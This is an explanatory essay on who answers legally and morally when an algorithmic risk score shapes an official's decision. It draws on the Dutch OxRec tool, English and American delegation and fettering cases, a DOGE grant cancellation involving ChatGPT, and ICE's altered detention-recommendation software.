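# Who Answers for an AI Risk Score That Shapes an Official's Decision

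## How a risk score reaches the official who decides

A risk score is a number or rank that a model assigns to a person to estimate how likely an event is, such as a new offence, a missed court date, a false benefit claim or harm to a child. Public bodies use risk scores in parole, bail, welfare, immigration and child protection. The law usually leaves the decision to a human official, who sees the score with the rest of the file and may disagree with it. By then, several organisations have shaped the score. If it is wrong, each can blame another, and legal systems differ on which must answer for it.

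This case is invented, but many of its details come from OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), which the three Dutch probation organisations began using in 2018 and have since paused for repairs. A prisoner applies for early release. A parole officer interviews him, reads his record, rings his sister about housing, and then answers thirteen multiple-choice questions in her agency's software. The screen shows "high risk, 52%" directly above a field for her own final judgement. She had been leaning towards "medium", but she enters "high". The parole board reads her report and refuses release. A year later, a university study finds that only about 40 in every 100 prisoners with such a score go on to reoffend, a rate that belongs under the label "medium".

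### From the screen back to the data

The officer controls the answers to the thirteen questions and her own conclusion. She could have made an override, a decision that departs from what the score suggests. How free she is to do so depends on the agency. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), found that probation staff had to complete OxRec in every advisory case, had to give reasons for departing from it, and could not see in their software how much each answer had counted. They also could not enter a severe mental illness. The original model gave such an illness extra weight, but the Dutch version assumed that nobody had one. An officer in that position can truthfully say that she did not choose the tool, its weights or the word "high", and that she could not work out why the figure was 52 and not 40.

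Her agency, the public body, chose the tool and made it compulsory. In the invented case it also drew the risk bands, the labels that each cover a range of scores. A threshold is the score at which one band ends and the next begins. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* (2025), an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives the bands for any new offence within two years as "low" up to 29%, "medium" from 30% to 49%, and "high" from 50%. For a violent offence, "high" starts at 30%. On the Static-99R, a points checklist that the same organisations use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, it starts at 19.6%. A 20% risk is therefore low, medium or high, depending on the tool and the offence. Dutch staff saw only the label for the Static-99R, without a percentage, and the Inspectorate warned that they might misread it. The agency can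 say that it built no model and assessed no prisoner. It adopted an instrument that researchers had published and told its staff to keep using their own judgement.

The supplier stands between the researchers and the agency, turning the formula into working software and designing the screen. It controls whether the code matches the formula, which matters, since the Dutch version of OxRec ran with coding errors for seven years. The supplier can say that it neither devised the formula nor decided to apply it to anyone. Sometimes there is no separate supplier, because the developer sells the finished product or the public body writes the code itself.

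The developer first chose which event to predict, over what period, from whose records, and using which facts about a person. It then estimated a weight for each answer. In the Inspectorate's example, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to a person's total and its absence adds nothing; the model converts the total into a percentage. Researchers at Oxford University estimated OxRec's weights from the records of Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch organisations applied them to prisoners, to convicted people who had never been in prison, and to suspects. They also defined eleven of the thirteen facts differently. In the Swedish data, a person was "in work" if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch organisations also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. A developer can say that it never met the prisoner and did not require anyone to score him.

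Even after this sorting, some choices have no single owner. The original OxRec included migration background. The Dutch organisations decided to leave it out, and the developer then gave everyone, whatever their origin, 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants.

### What the number means

The 52% means that the model predicts about 52 of every 100 people with the same answers will reoffend within two years, but the officer cannot tell from the score which people those will be.

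Validation tests whether such a prediction deserves trust by comparing the model's predictions with what happened in the population where the public body uses it. Part of this is checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should reoffend. If only 10 do, the model has overstated the risk, as the invented score does.

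The other common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well the scores rank people. Each person who reoffended is paired with each person who did not, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If two reoffenders scored 60 and 40, and two people who did not reoffend scored 50 and 20, the reoffender has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. OxRec reached 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, a fall from "reasonable" to "limited" on the scale the Inspectorate uses.

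A model can rank people well but give them inaccurate percentages. Halving every score would make the percentages useless, but it wouldn't change the AUC, because people would stay in the same order. OxRec's percentages needed correcting in opposite directions in two countries. The Dutch validation showed that they were too high, so the developer lowered everyone's result in the same way. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* that the model underestimated reoffending until they updated it. A uniform correction like the Dutch one can fix the average, but it doesn't improve the ranking or make it worse.

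Moving a risk threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Rebecca Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses an example in which a system must sort 23 shapes. If the shapes were prisoners, 14 of them would reoffend. The tool labels seven prisoners "high", of whom four reoffend and three do not (false positives). It misses the other ten who reoffend (false negatives). The tool has therefore classified 10 of the 23 correctly, found 4 of the 14 reoffenders, and been right in 4 of its 7 warnings. A brochure could accurately report any of these figures. A lower threshold would probably catch some of the ten, but it would also flag more people who would not have reoffended. Williams points out that the best measure depends on which errors are most serious. In parole, that means weighing some people's liberty against other people's safety,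 which data alone cannot settle. The Dutch entry in the Algorithm Register nonetheless presents OxRec's cut-offs as the product of scientific analysis and does not name who chose them.

### Three senses of "answer for"

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, having a court quash it, or paying damages for the harm it caused. People confuse these meanings, but who answers in the parole case depends on which one is meant.

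The prisoner will ask the officer about his score, but she can explain only her interview notes and her conclusion, not the 52%. OxRec's developers published its formula and weights in a scientific journal, so anyone with the article and the prisoner's thirteen answers could work out which facts raised his score. The officer doesn't have that explanation in front of her.

A court can quash a public body's decision through judicial review, which examines whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. In England and Wales, the judge broadly asks whether the body had the power it used, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required, and stayed within the bounds of reason. If the body failed any of these tests, the court will usually quash the decision, which then has no legal effect, and send the matter back. The court decides whether the refusal stands,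 not whether the prisoner is dangerous, so the parole board may refuse release again if it does so lawfully. Federal courts in the United States review federal agencies in a comparable way under the Administrative Procedure Act, while state parole boards come under state law.

An order of this kind cancels only one refusal. Unless the prisoner also challenges the agency's policy of using the tool, the model will still produce 52% for the next man with the same answers. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim 2024) argues that judicial review of American agencies is too sporadic, and too focused on individual errors, to catch systemic faults. Dutch figures support this argument, because staff ran OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and a judge who reviews a single case sees only one of those results.

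In England and Wales, an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. The claimant needs a separate ground, such as negligence or a breach of human rights, so a court may overturn the board's decision without ordering it to pay anything. The defendant need not be the body that took the decision, and claimants have also sued suppliers. A supplier may therefore, in principle, owe damages over a decision it had no power to take.

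### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the moral side of this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a decision of the modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected blaming either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and argued for judging each person's own part in the decision.

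Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission was a cause of it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The parole officer might say that any colleague would also have entered "high". Thompson replies that if this excuses her, it excuses every colleague too, and then nobody is responsible. She might say that she had to use the tool, but she could override it, so the rule narrowed her options without removing them. The agency might say that it did not know the scores ran too high. But ignorance excuses only those who were not negligent, and for Thompson it is enough that a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind. Given the Dutch and English results, an agency that imports a model from another country can hardly claim to be surprised when the percentages are wrong.

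Even so, he concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the total for which its members can fairly be blamed individually. To prevent future harm, he argues, the organisation should appoint people with enough independence and knowledge to monitor and correct its structure, and hold them to account if they fail. He notes the irony that this creates more hands. The Dutch probation organisations had nobody in that role. The Inspectorate found that no single person or body was responsible for using and maintaining the tools, that knowledge of them was scattered across three organisations, and that advice about them was ad hoc.

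Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) starts from cases in which the public readily found someone to blame. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The operators had shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had put up with clogging filters for weeks.

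The two ideas describe opposite outcomes, since blame spreads among many hands until nobody carries it but collects on the nearest person in a crumple zone. Elish says her concept explains how operators come to fill gaps in accountability, not why those gaps arise, and one of her own examples involves many hands but no crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Programmers, managers and executives had all contributed, which makes it a standard example of many hands. Yet the technicians escaped blame. They had no way of seeing the malfunction, and by the time the press took notice, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

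Elish studied accidents and their press coverage, mainly in the United States, and set aside legal liability, so applying her idea to parole is an extrapolation. It suggests that an officer risks more blame for overriding a "high" score than for following it. If she overrides the score and the man she helps to release kills someone, reporters will ask that same day who was responsible, and her name is on the report. If she follows it and he stays in prison unnecessarily, no event draws attention to the mistake. He cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble, and the error will show up only in statistics, if at all.

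Thompson wants organisations to name responsible people, while Elish's cases are a warning about whom they name. According to the Dutch entry in the Algorithm Register, "the professional always makes the final choice". But a professional who cannot see the weights, did not set the bands and must justify every departure has little of the independence and knowledge that Thompson wanted an overseer to have. Making that professional the one person to ask therefore settles the problem of many hands only on paper.

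## Delegation: has the official handed the decision to someone else?

The Dutch assurance that the professional always makes the final choice is also a legal claim that courts can test. When a legislature gives a power to a particular person or body, letting anyone else exercise it is unlawful delegation unless the law allows it. Williams lists this ban among the ordinary rules of judicial review in English law, and American courts enforce a version of it against federal agencies. If a prisoner in England could show that the supplier of a risk score had in effect refused his release, a court could quash the refusal even if the score was accurate.

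### Who may act for whom in English law

The Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). A statutory scheme let local boards suspend dockers without pay. The London board left discipline to its port manager, who suspended several men after a dispute about their work. The court held that the suspensions had no legal effect. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that taking away a man's pay for misconduct was a judicial kind of function, and that a body cannot delegate such a function unless the legislation permits it, expressly or by necessary implication. The board could not validate the suspensions by approving them later, because it had no power to let the manager decide in the first place.

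The point about later approval means that if a statute requires a parole board to decide, its members can't let a model refuse fifty prisoners and then sign the list. *Barnard* also shows why a court may care who decided even when the result would have been the same. The dockers had a right to a decision by a body that included their own side, not by a single manager, however fair.

Ministers are in a different position. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an assistant secretary in a ministry signed a wartime order taking over a food company's factory. The company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter, but the Court of Appeal upheld the order. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so their officials act in their name. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own, so strictly speaking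 there is no delegation. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and for leaving it to someone too junior if that happened.

Only part of this reasoning applies to a model. The practical argument applies because no minister could personally assess tens of thousands of people a year. The constitutional argument applies less well because Lord Greene was describing civil servants inside a department, whom a minister can instruct and question. A department could rely on *Carltona* for the caseworker who reads the score, but relying on it for the score itself would extend the case a long way. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt, as in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation.

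An official can also give up a power by formally making a decision but obeying someone else in making it, which lawyers call acting under dictation. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the Minister of Housing dismissed the planning appeal of a company that wanted to dig sand and gravel from farmland. His policy was to refuse mineral working on land of that kind if the Minister of Agriculture objected, as he did here. Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal. The housing minister was free to have a policy and to give the agricultural objection great weight, but he had treated it as conclusive, and so had let a colleague with no power over the appeal decide it.

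### Advice, facts and the last word in American law

American courts have paid particular attention to who receives the power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, in agreement with unions representing most of its miners, fix working hours for the whole industry. The justices objected most to giving this power to private businesses, whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they would bind. The supplier of a risk score is also a private business, but it has no such conflict with the prisoner and gains nothing if he stays in prison. It wants to sell the tool and have customers trust it. *Carter Coal* also concerned general rules made under the federal constitution, whereas a state parole board decides individual cases under state law, so the case is at most an analogy.

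*U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, fits risk scores better. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with competitors. The FCC left some of those decisions to state regulators, and the court held that it had no authority to do so. The court presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorized it. It reasoned that when an outsider decides, the public can no longer tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsider may pursue its own aims.

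Under the court's ruling, an agency may ask others to collect facts or recommend a policy, as long as it makes the final decision itself. An agency that merely approves whatever the outsider sends has still handed over the decision, even if it calls the material "advice" or vaguely claims that it could have stepped in.

The Supreme Court later accepted an arrangement in which outsiders did much of the work. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, among others. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of certain revenues into it. A private non-profit company projects how much the fund will need, and that amount is divided by the revenues to give the percentage. For example, if the fund needs $2 billion and the revenues are $6 billion, the rate is one third. The figures took effect unless the FCC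 acted within 14 days, and opponents argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The company worked under the FCC's rules and supervision, and the FCC could reject its projections, so the decision remained the FCC's.

A supplier that only runs a formula the public body chose and understands is like the fund's administrator. It is less like the administrator if it also chose the event to predict, the weights and the cut-offs, and keeps them secret. The FCC could check the administrator's projections against its own rules, but an agency that doesn't know how a score was calculated would struggle to correct it and could only refuse to use it.

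### The argument against a risk score

Applied to the parole case, the complaint of unlawful delegation has four steps:

1. The statute gives the power to release prisoners to the parole board.
2. The score settles whether the board releases this prisoner.
3. Whoever settles the result exercises the power.
4. The supplier produces the score, so the supplier has exercised the board's power.

It is usually easy to tell from the statute who holds the power to decide, but the answer can weaken the complaint. In the invented case, the board holds that power, and the officer who typed "high" only advises it. Even if she copied the rating from the screen without thinking, she had no power to release anyone and so could not have given it away. The prisoner would have to show that the board also treated her "high" as settling the matter. The complaint is simpler when a benefits official both sees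 the score and decides the claim.

Whether the score settled the result is a question of fact, and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to establish that it did. Suppose two officials each follow the score in 95 cases out of 100. One reads every file and finds that the score is usually right. The other follows it because overriding it requires filling out a form and talking to her manager. Their rates of agreement are the same, but only the second resembles the housing minister in *Lavender*. A court would need to know what the official was free to do and what she looked at. The Dutch probation staff were free to depart from OxRec, at least on paper.

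In Estonia, challengers supported by a campaigning organisation contested a large number of tree-felling permits, claiming among other things that artificial intelligence had taken the decisions. Estonian law does not allow AI to decide where an authority has discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf describes the litigation in her contribution to Zußner and Wang (2026), *Case 1*, which compares how several legal systems would treat an automated refusal. In two judgments of December 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court accepted that the forestry authority could use electronic tools, including AI, but held that it remained responsible for the legality and justification of a decision that a computer program had proposed. The claim about AI failed because the authority had not used it, and the tools it did use left its staff free to choose. The court's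 remarks therefore show how it would approach a case involving AI, but it has not yet had to decide when a recommendation leaves an official too little room to choose.

### Consulting a model and consulting an expert

A tool can settle a result without its maker exercising a power. If the law takes away the licence of every driver above a fixed alcohol limit, the breath test settles who loses a licence, but its manufacturer isn't punishing drivers, because the legislature chose the limit and the test only supplies a fact. A risk score supplies less, since even a well-calibrated figure of 52% leaves open whether 52% is too much. If the board treats the label "high" as final, whoever set the threshold for that label at 50% has answered that question for the board.

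Defenders of risk scores reply that an official who consults a model is using it as officials have always used experts. When a parole board reads a psychologist's report, is persuaded and follows it, nobody thinks the psychologist has released or detained anyone. *U.S. Telecom* permits such advice. The dock board in *Barnard* could presumably have asked its port manager to investigate and recommend a penalty, as long as its members then decided for themselves.

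The comparison mostly holds. Board members can ask the psychologist why she considers this man dangerous, tell her something she missed and hear her change her mind. The Dutch staff could do none of this with OxRec. But an expert who refuses to explain herself is still only an adviser, though a poor one, and a board that cannot question her can still reject her advice. Under the law of delegation, the reply therefore succeeds wherever the official really can reject the score.

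The model's opacity matters because an officer who cannot tell how the model reached its figure still has the right to disagree but has little basis for doing so. *U.S. Telecom* suggests that an American court should check whether a federal agency really had the last word, as it claims. *Consumers' Research* is more favourable to the agency, because the Court gave weight to the FCC's power to reject the figures even though they could take effect if it did nothing. The two decisions can be reconciled, because the fund's administrator applied the FCC's own policy and left the FCC little to second-guess, whereas in *U.S. Telecom* the FCC had handed state regulators the very judgement that Congress wanted it to make. A risk model with built-in cut-offs partly resembles each arrangement.

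### When nobody has made up their mind

If software issues a refusal and no human has formed a view, there may be no decision at all, even by the model. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raises this possibility.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An officer typed details into a computer template for bulk letters and did not read the result before it went out. In the letter, the Office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The Office then told him that he still owed the interest, and later that the letter had been a mistake. He argued that the Office had already decided to cancel most of the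 interest and could not decide again.

All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that cancelling the interest required someone with authority to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He mistakenly thought he lacked the power to cancel so much. The judges conceded that this might look unfair, but they expected such mix-ups to be rare.

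Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision starts with a human mind was fast becoming outdated, and he pointed to Australian legislation, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, that already lets a computer program make an agency's decisions. In his view, a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. People could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but this letter came from the right office, on the right subject, through an officer with authority to act. He warned that without such a test, officials could disown what they had sent by pointing to their private thoughts. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stood (The Tax Institute, 2018).

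Applied to risk scores, the majority's test has odd results. If software refused parole and no one considered the case, neither the supplier nor the board would have made a decision, and the application would still be pending. That might help the prisoner, but an automatic letter granting release would not be a decision either. The test is also easy to pass, because an officer who sees "high" and types "high" has reached a conclusion, even if it took her two seconds. *Pintarich* therefore covers cases where no one thought about the outcome, but gives little guidance on cases where someone thought about it only superficially. The majority accepted that their general description of a decision may not suit every legal issue.

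Kerr's approach seems better for automated refusals. It treats the refusal as the public body's act, which the person can challenge as unlawful, and it prevents the body from escaping review by proving that nobody thought about the case. Other legal systems can reach the same result. In *Case 1*, an online form blocks a restaurant owner's claim for a bonus without showing which condition she has failed to meet. Matthias Zußner, writing on Austria, treats the block as a formal refusal that she could appeal to an administrative court. The court would make its own findings of fact and could itself decide whether she was entitled to the bonus.

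### Whose decision it was instead

The last step in the argument, from the score to the supplier, is the weakest because a supplier cannot make the board use its product or follow the result. The step becomes more plausible if the supplier also set the cut-offs and the public body adopted them without reviewing them, since the supplier would then have judged how much risk is too much. Delegation depends on whether someone exercised a power that the statute gave to someone else. Some other areas of law apply different tests. A score can itself count as the decision under European data-protection law, and a claimant who wants damages may argue that the supplier acted as the public body's agent.

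A recent American case shows that someone other than the official or the maker of the AI can end up making the decision. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) of the federal district court in New York ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Congress had given the head of the Endowment the power to award grants, normally after hearing from an advisory council of private citizens on each application. In March 2025, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President, arrived to review the grants. By then, the Endowment's staff had rated each grant "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for its connection to subjects the new administration opposed, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

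One of the two, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to answer, in under 120 characters, whether each related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI and had no idea how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes. Fox copied its answers into the spreadsheets from which he and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, drew up the final lists.

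Michael McDonald, the Endowment's acting chairman, received those lists without knowing that ChatGPT had played any part. He objected to cancelling projects that the spreadsheet showed to have no DEI component, but added in the same email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". The two men rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with his name typed at the bottom. McDonald held the power to decide, but he only gave advice, and the people who would ordinarily have advised him made the decision.

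McMahon held that DOGE had acted without any legal authority, because Congress had given it no power over these grants. She based that conclusion on what Fox and Cavanaugh did, and it would have been the same if they had sorted the grants by hand. If McDonald had read the spreadsheet and chosen for himself, it would have been much harder to prove that DOGE had taken over his role. McMahon also found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, regardless of who in the government had made the decision.

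When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, she held that it could not treat them as the act of an independent party. Once officials adopt an AI system's classifications as part of their official actions, she held, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. The case concerned grants and a general-purpose chatbot, not people and a validated model, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a tool that an agency has bought, named in its procedures and told its staff to use, so the agency would struggle to present the tool's score as somebody else's work.

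In the parole case, this points to the agency that employs the officer rather than to the supplier, because the agency made the tool compulsory and set "high" at 50%. If the parole board refuses everyone the agency labels "high", its position is close to that of the housing minister in *Lavender*, who let another public body, the Minister of Agriculture, decide his appeals by objecting. The Minister of Agriculture could have withdrawn his objection to a particular farm, however, whereas the threshold is the same for every prisoner. If the board set the threshold itself, it is following its own rule and no outsider has dictated its decision.

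## Fettered discretion: when a score becomes a fixed rule

A parole board that refuses everyone above a risk score threshold it chose itself has not delegated its power, but in England it may still have acted unlawfully by fettering its discretion. Fettering means tying a power to choose to a fixed rule, so that individual circumstances cannot change the result. Unlike in a delegation case, the right person decides, but she decides every such case in advance when she adopts the rule. The housing minister in *Lavender* came close to both delegating and fettering, because his own policy made another minister's objection conclusive.

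### When a policy is lawful

English courts allow officials to apply a general policy to individual cases. In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames wanted to build a deep-water wharf. The port authority refused permission because Parliament had given the authority the job of providing such facilities. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because the authority had first considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that a body may adopt a policy for proper reasons, tell an applicant what it is, hear him, and then decide against him unless there is something exceptional in his case. He contrasted this with a body that resolves not to hear any application of a particular kind, whoever makes it.

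The House of Lords, then the highest British court, went further in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). Parliament had allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost. The Board decided to pay nothing for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so about £800,000 in grants at the normal rate depended on the rule.

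Lord Reid found nothing wrong with it. He said that a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". The ministry may apply that rule if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", and it need not hold an oral hearing. The officials had met this standard by carefully considering everything the company put to them, even though they did not change their position.

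Not all of this reasoning applies to a parole board. The statute in *British Oxygen* provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants and gave no guidance on when it should. Lord Reid accepted that where an Act does indicate a policy, the official must follow it. A statute that requires a parole board to consider whether a particular prisoner is dangerous therefore leaves less room for a general rule than one that authorises grants for machinery.

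### A score as the policy

Suppose the board announces that it will refuse anyone who scores 50% or more, barring exceptional circumstances. On its face, that is the kind of policy Bankes approved. Fettering concerns whether the board will consider facts outside the score, such as a stroke last month that left the prisoner unable to walk. The score includes thirteen answers about him, which arguably makes the rule more individual than the £25 limit, but those answers don't show whether the board will consider anything else. The threshold is a lawful policy if the board will read about the stroke and could release him because of it, but not if a clerk returns his letter because he scored 52%.

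A prisoner may also have a new argument about the rule itself. Lord Reid thought that an authority may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing its policy. The university study in the invented case, which found the predicted risk too high, provides such an argument. It affects everyone just above the threshold, but the officer who interviews the prisoner cannot act on it because she cannot move the threshold. The public body's willingness to listen has little effect unless someone there can receive the study and change the threshold.

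American federal courts seldom use the term "fettering", but they apply similar limits. They ask whether the statute requires an individual decision, and whether the agency has made a binding rule without first publishing it and inviting comments, as federal law usually requires. The Supreme Court held in *Reno v. Flores* (1993) that an agency required to make individual decisions may still use presumptions and general rules. To decide whether a guideline is really a binding rule, courts look at how the agency uses it. In 1994 a federal appeals court treated a schedule of fines as binding partly because the FCC had used it in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. State courts have also limited the use of risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a risk score as long as it was not determinative.

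### Settings that work like rules

An agency can bind its officials without telling them to obey a score, for example by removing an outcome from the tool's options. If the software can recommend "detain" or "ask a supervisor" but never "release", an officer who wants to release someone has to do it without the tool's support, however low the person's risk.

Menus can also limit the reasoning an official gives. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes eCAT, a program that American disability examiners must use when they first assess a claim. It leads them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation that a court may later read. In one update, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from using one rule to direct a decision, but did not amend the regulation. The agency said this was to prevent inadvertent use, so the update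 may only have blocked a mistake. Talbert worries that a judge reading the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner rejected a line of reasoning or the software never offered it.

Another way is to demand written reasons only for an override. If each explanation takes five minutes, an official who disagrees with ten recommendations in a day spends fifty minutes on explanations she could avoid by agreeing. Small burdens like this change what officials do. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, cites research by Jonathan Mummolo on New York's police, who stopped fewer people once they had to document each stop more fully. Their searches also turned up contraband more often. Requiring reasons can therefore improve decisions, but requiring them only for overrides is objectionable because the agency then chooses which kind of mistake is easier for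 its staff to make.

The agency can also fill in the recommendation by default. If the field for the parole officer's own judgement already said "high" when she opened the form, she would agree by doing nothing. She could still delete the word, so a court might not call this a fetter. But she would now need a reason to remove "high" rather than a reason to write it. The fund's figures in *Consumers' Research* also took effect by default.

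### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the most direct of these methods. When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, the law often lets its officers choose between detention and release while the case proceeds. They may release a person who shows that he is not dangerous and is likely to attend his hearings. In January 2013, ICE deployed software called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help officers choose. The software rated each person's danger and flight risk, and could recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention, or referral to a supervisor.

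ICE apparently removed the bond recommendation in about 2015, and it removed the recommendation to release in June 2017. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018) recounts that a spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters and said staff could still override the tool.

Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, whom ICE's New York office had detained, sued on behalf of everyone in their position. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. According to the complaint by the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020), the office also treated the tool's recommendations to detain as effectively binding. David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science, analysed ICE's own records for the plaintiffs. His figures for New York appear in *Velesaca v. Decker* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020).

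| Outcome in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: offered bond | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Rated low for danger and flight: released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Rated low for danger and flight: offered bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
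| Rated low for danger and flight: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

ICE denied having a no-release policy and did not argue that one would be lawful. Its deputy director in New York swore that officers considered each person individually, and that most of those they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in fiscal year 2019). Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that this could explain a low release rate but not a sudden fall in it. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested changed markedly around 2017, and the record showed that it was arresting more people with no criminal background. He concluded that ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data strongly showed.

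He therefore held that the plaintiffs would probably succeed. The immigration statute and ICE's regulations required individual decisions. An agency must follow its own regulations and may not change a policy silently. His preliminary injunction, which applied while the case continued, barred the New York director from treating release more strictly than the office had before 6 June 2017. It did not cover people whose bond requests an immigration judge had already heard.

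The tool played a small part in this reasoning. Its ratings identified the low-risk people whom ICE was detaining anyway. ICE also relied on the tool, arguing that it was referring more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein answered that neither point explained why refusals had risen so sharply, and noted that ICE seemed to have altered the tool to recommend release less often. He did not hold that deleting a recommendation was unlawful in itself. His reasoning would apply equally if managers had left the software unchanged and told officers to stop releasing people.

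The order did not mention the tool either. In December 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union asked the court to enforce the injunction, saying ICE's own witness had testified that the agency still used the 2017 version. The plaintiffs wanted the judge to order ICE to restore the earlier version, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. By their account, the court had forbidden the policy, but the setting that helped carry it out was still in place.

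### How much did the software change?

Hausman later tried to measure the software's effect by comparing ICE's decisions shortly before and after the change of 5 June 2017. If the people ICE arrested in those weeks were otherwise similar, a sudden shift in outcomes probably came from the tool. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more willing to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now made that recommendation in more than 90% of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone.

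He had worked for the plaintiffs, but his method doesn't depend on that, and he reports its limits. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds and changed the scores for flight risk at the same time, and he could not separate the effect of the changed scores from the effect of the missing recommendation.

The national estimate also suggests that the software explains only part of what happened in New York. Halving the release rate there would have left it at about 15%, but it fell below 2%. The two calculations cover different periods, so they can't show exactly how much of the drop the software caused. But they are consistent with the plaintiffs' claim that the New York office had also adopted a stricter policy of its own.

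### The Home Office's list of cases

The British Home Office uses a milder design in its tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies rules that the department wrote to pick out migrants' records and recommend, in order of priority, what staff should consider doing next. It ranks people for official attention, though it isn't a risk score in the strict sense, since the Home Office says it was not trained on data and does no profiling. A member of staff must accept or reject each recommendation.

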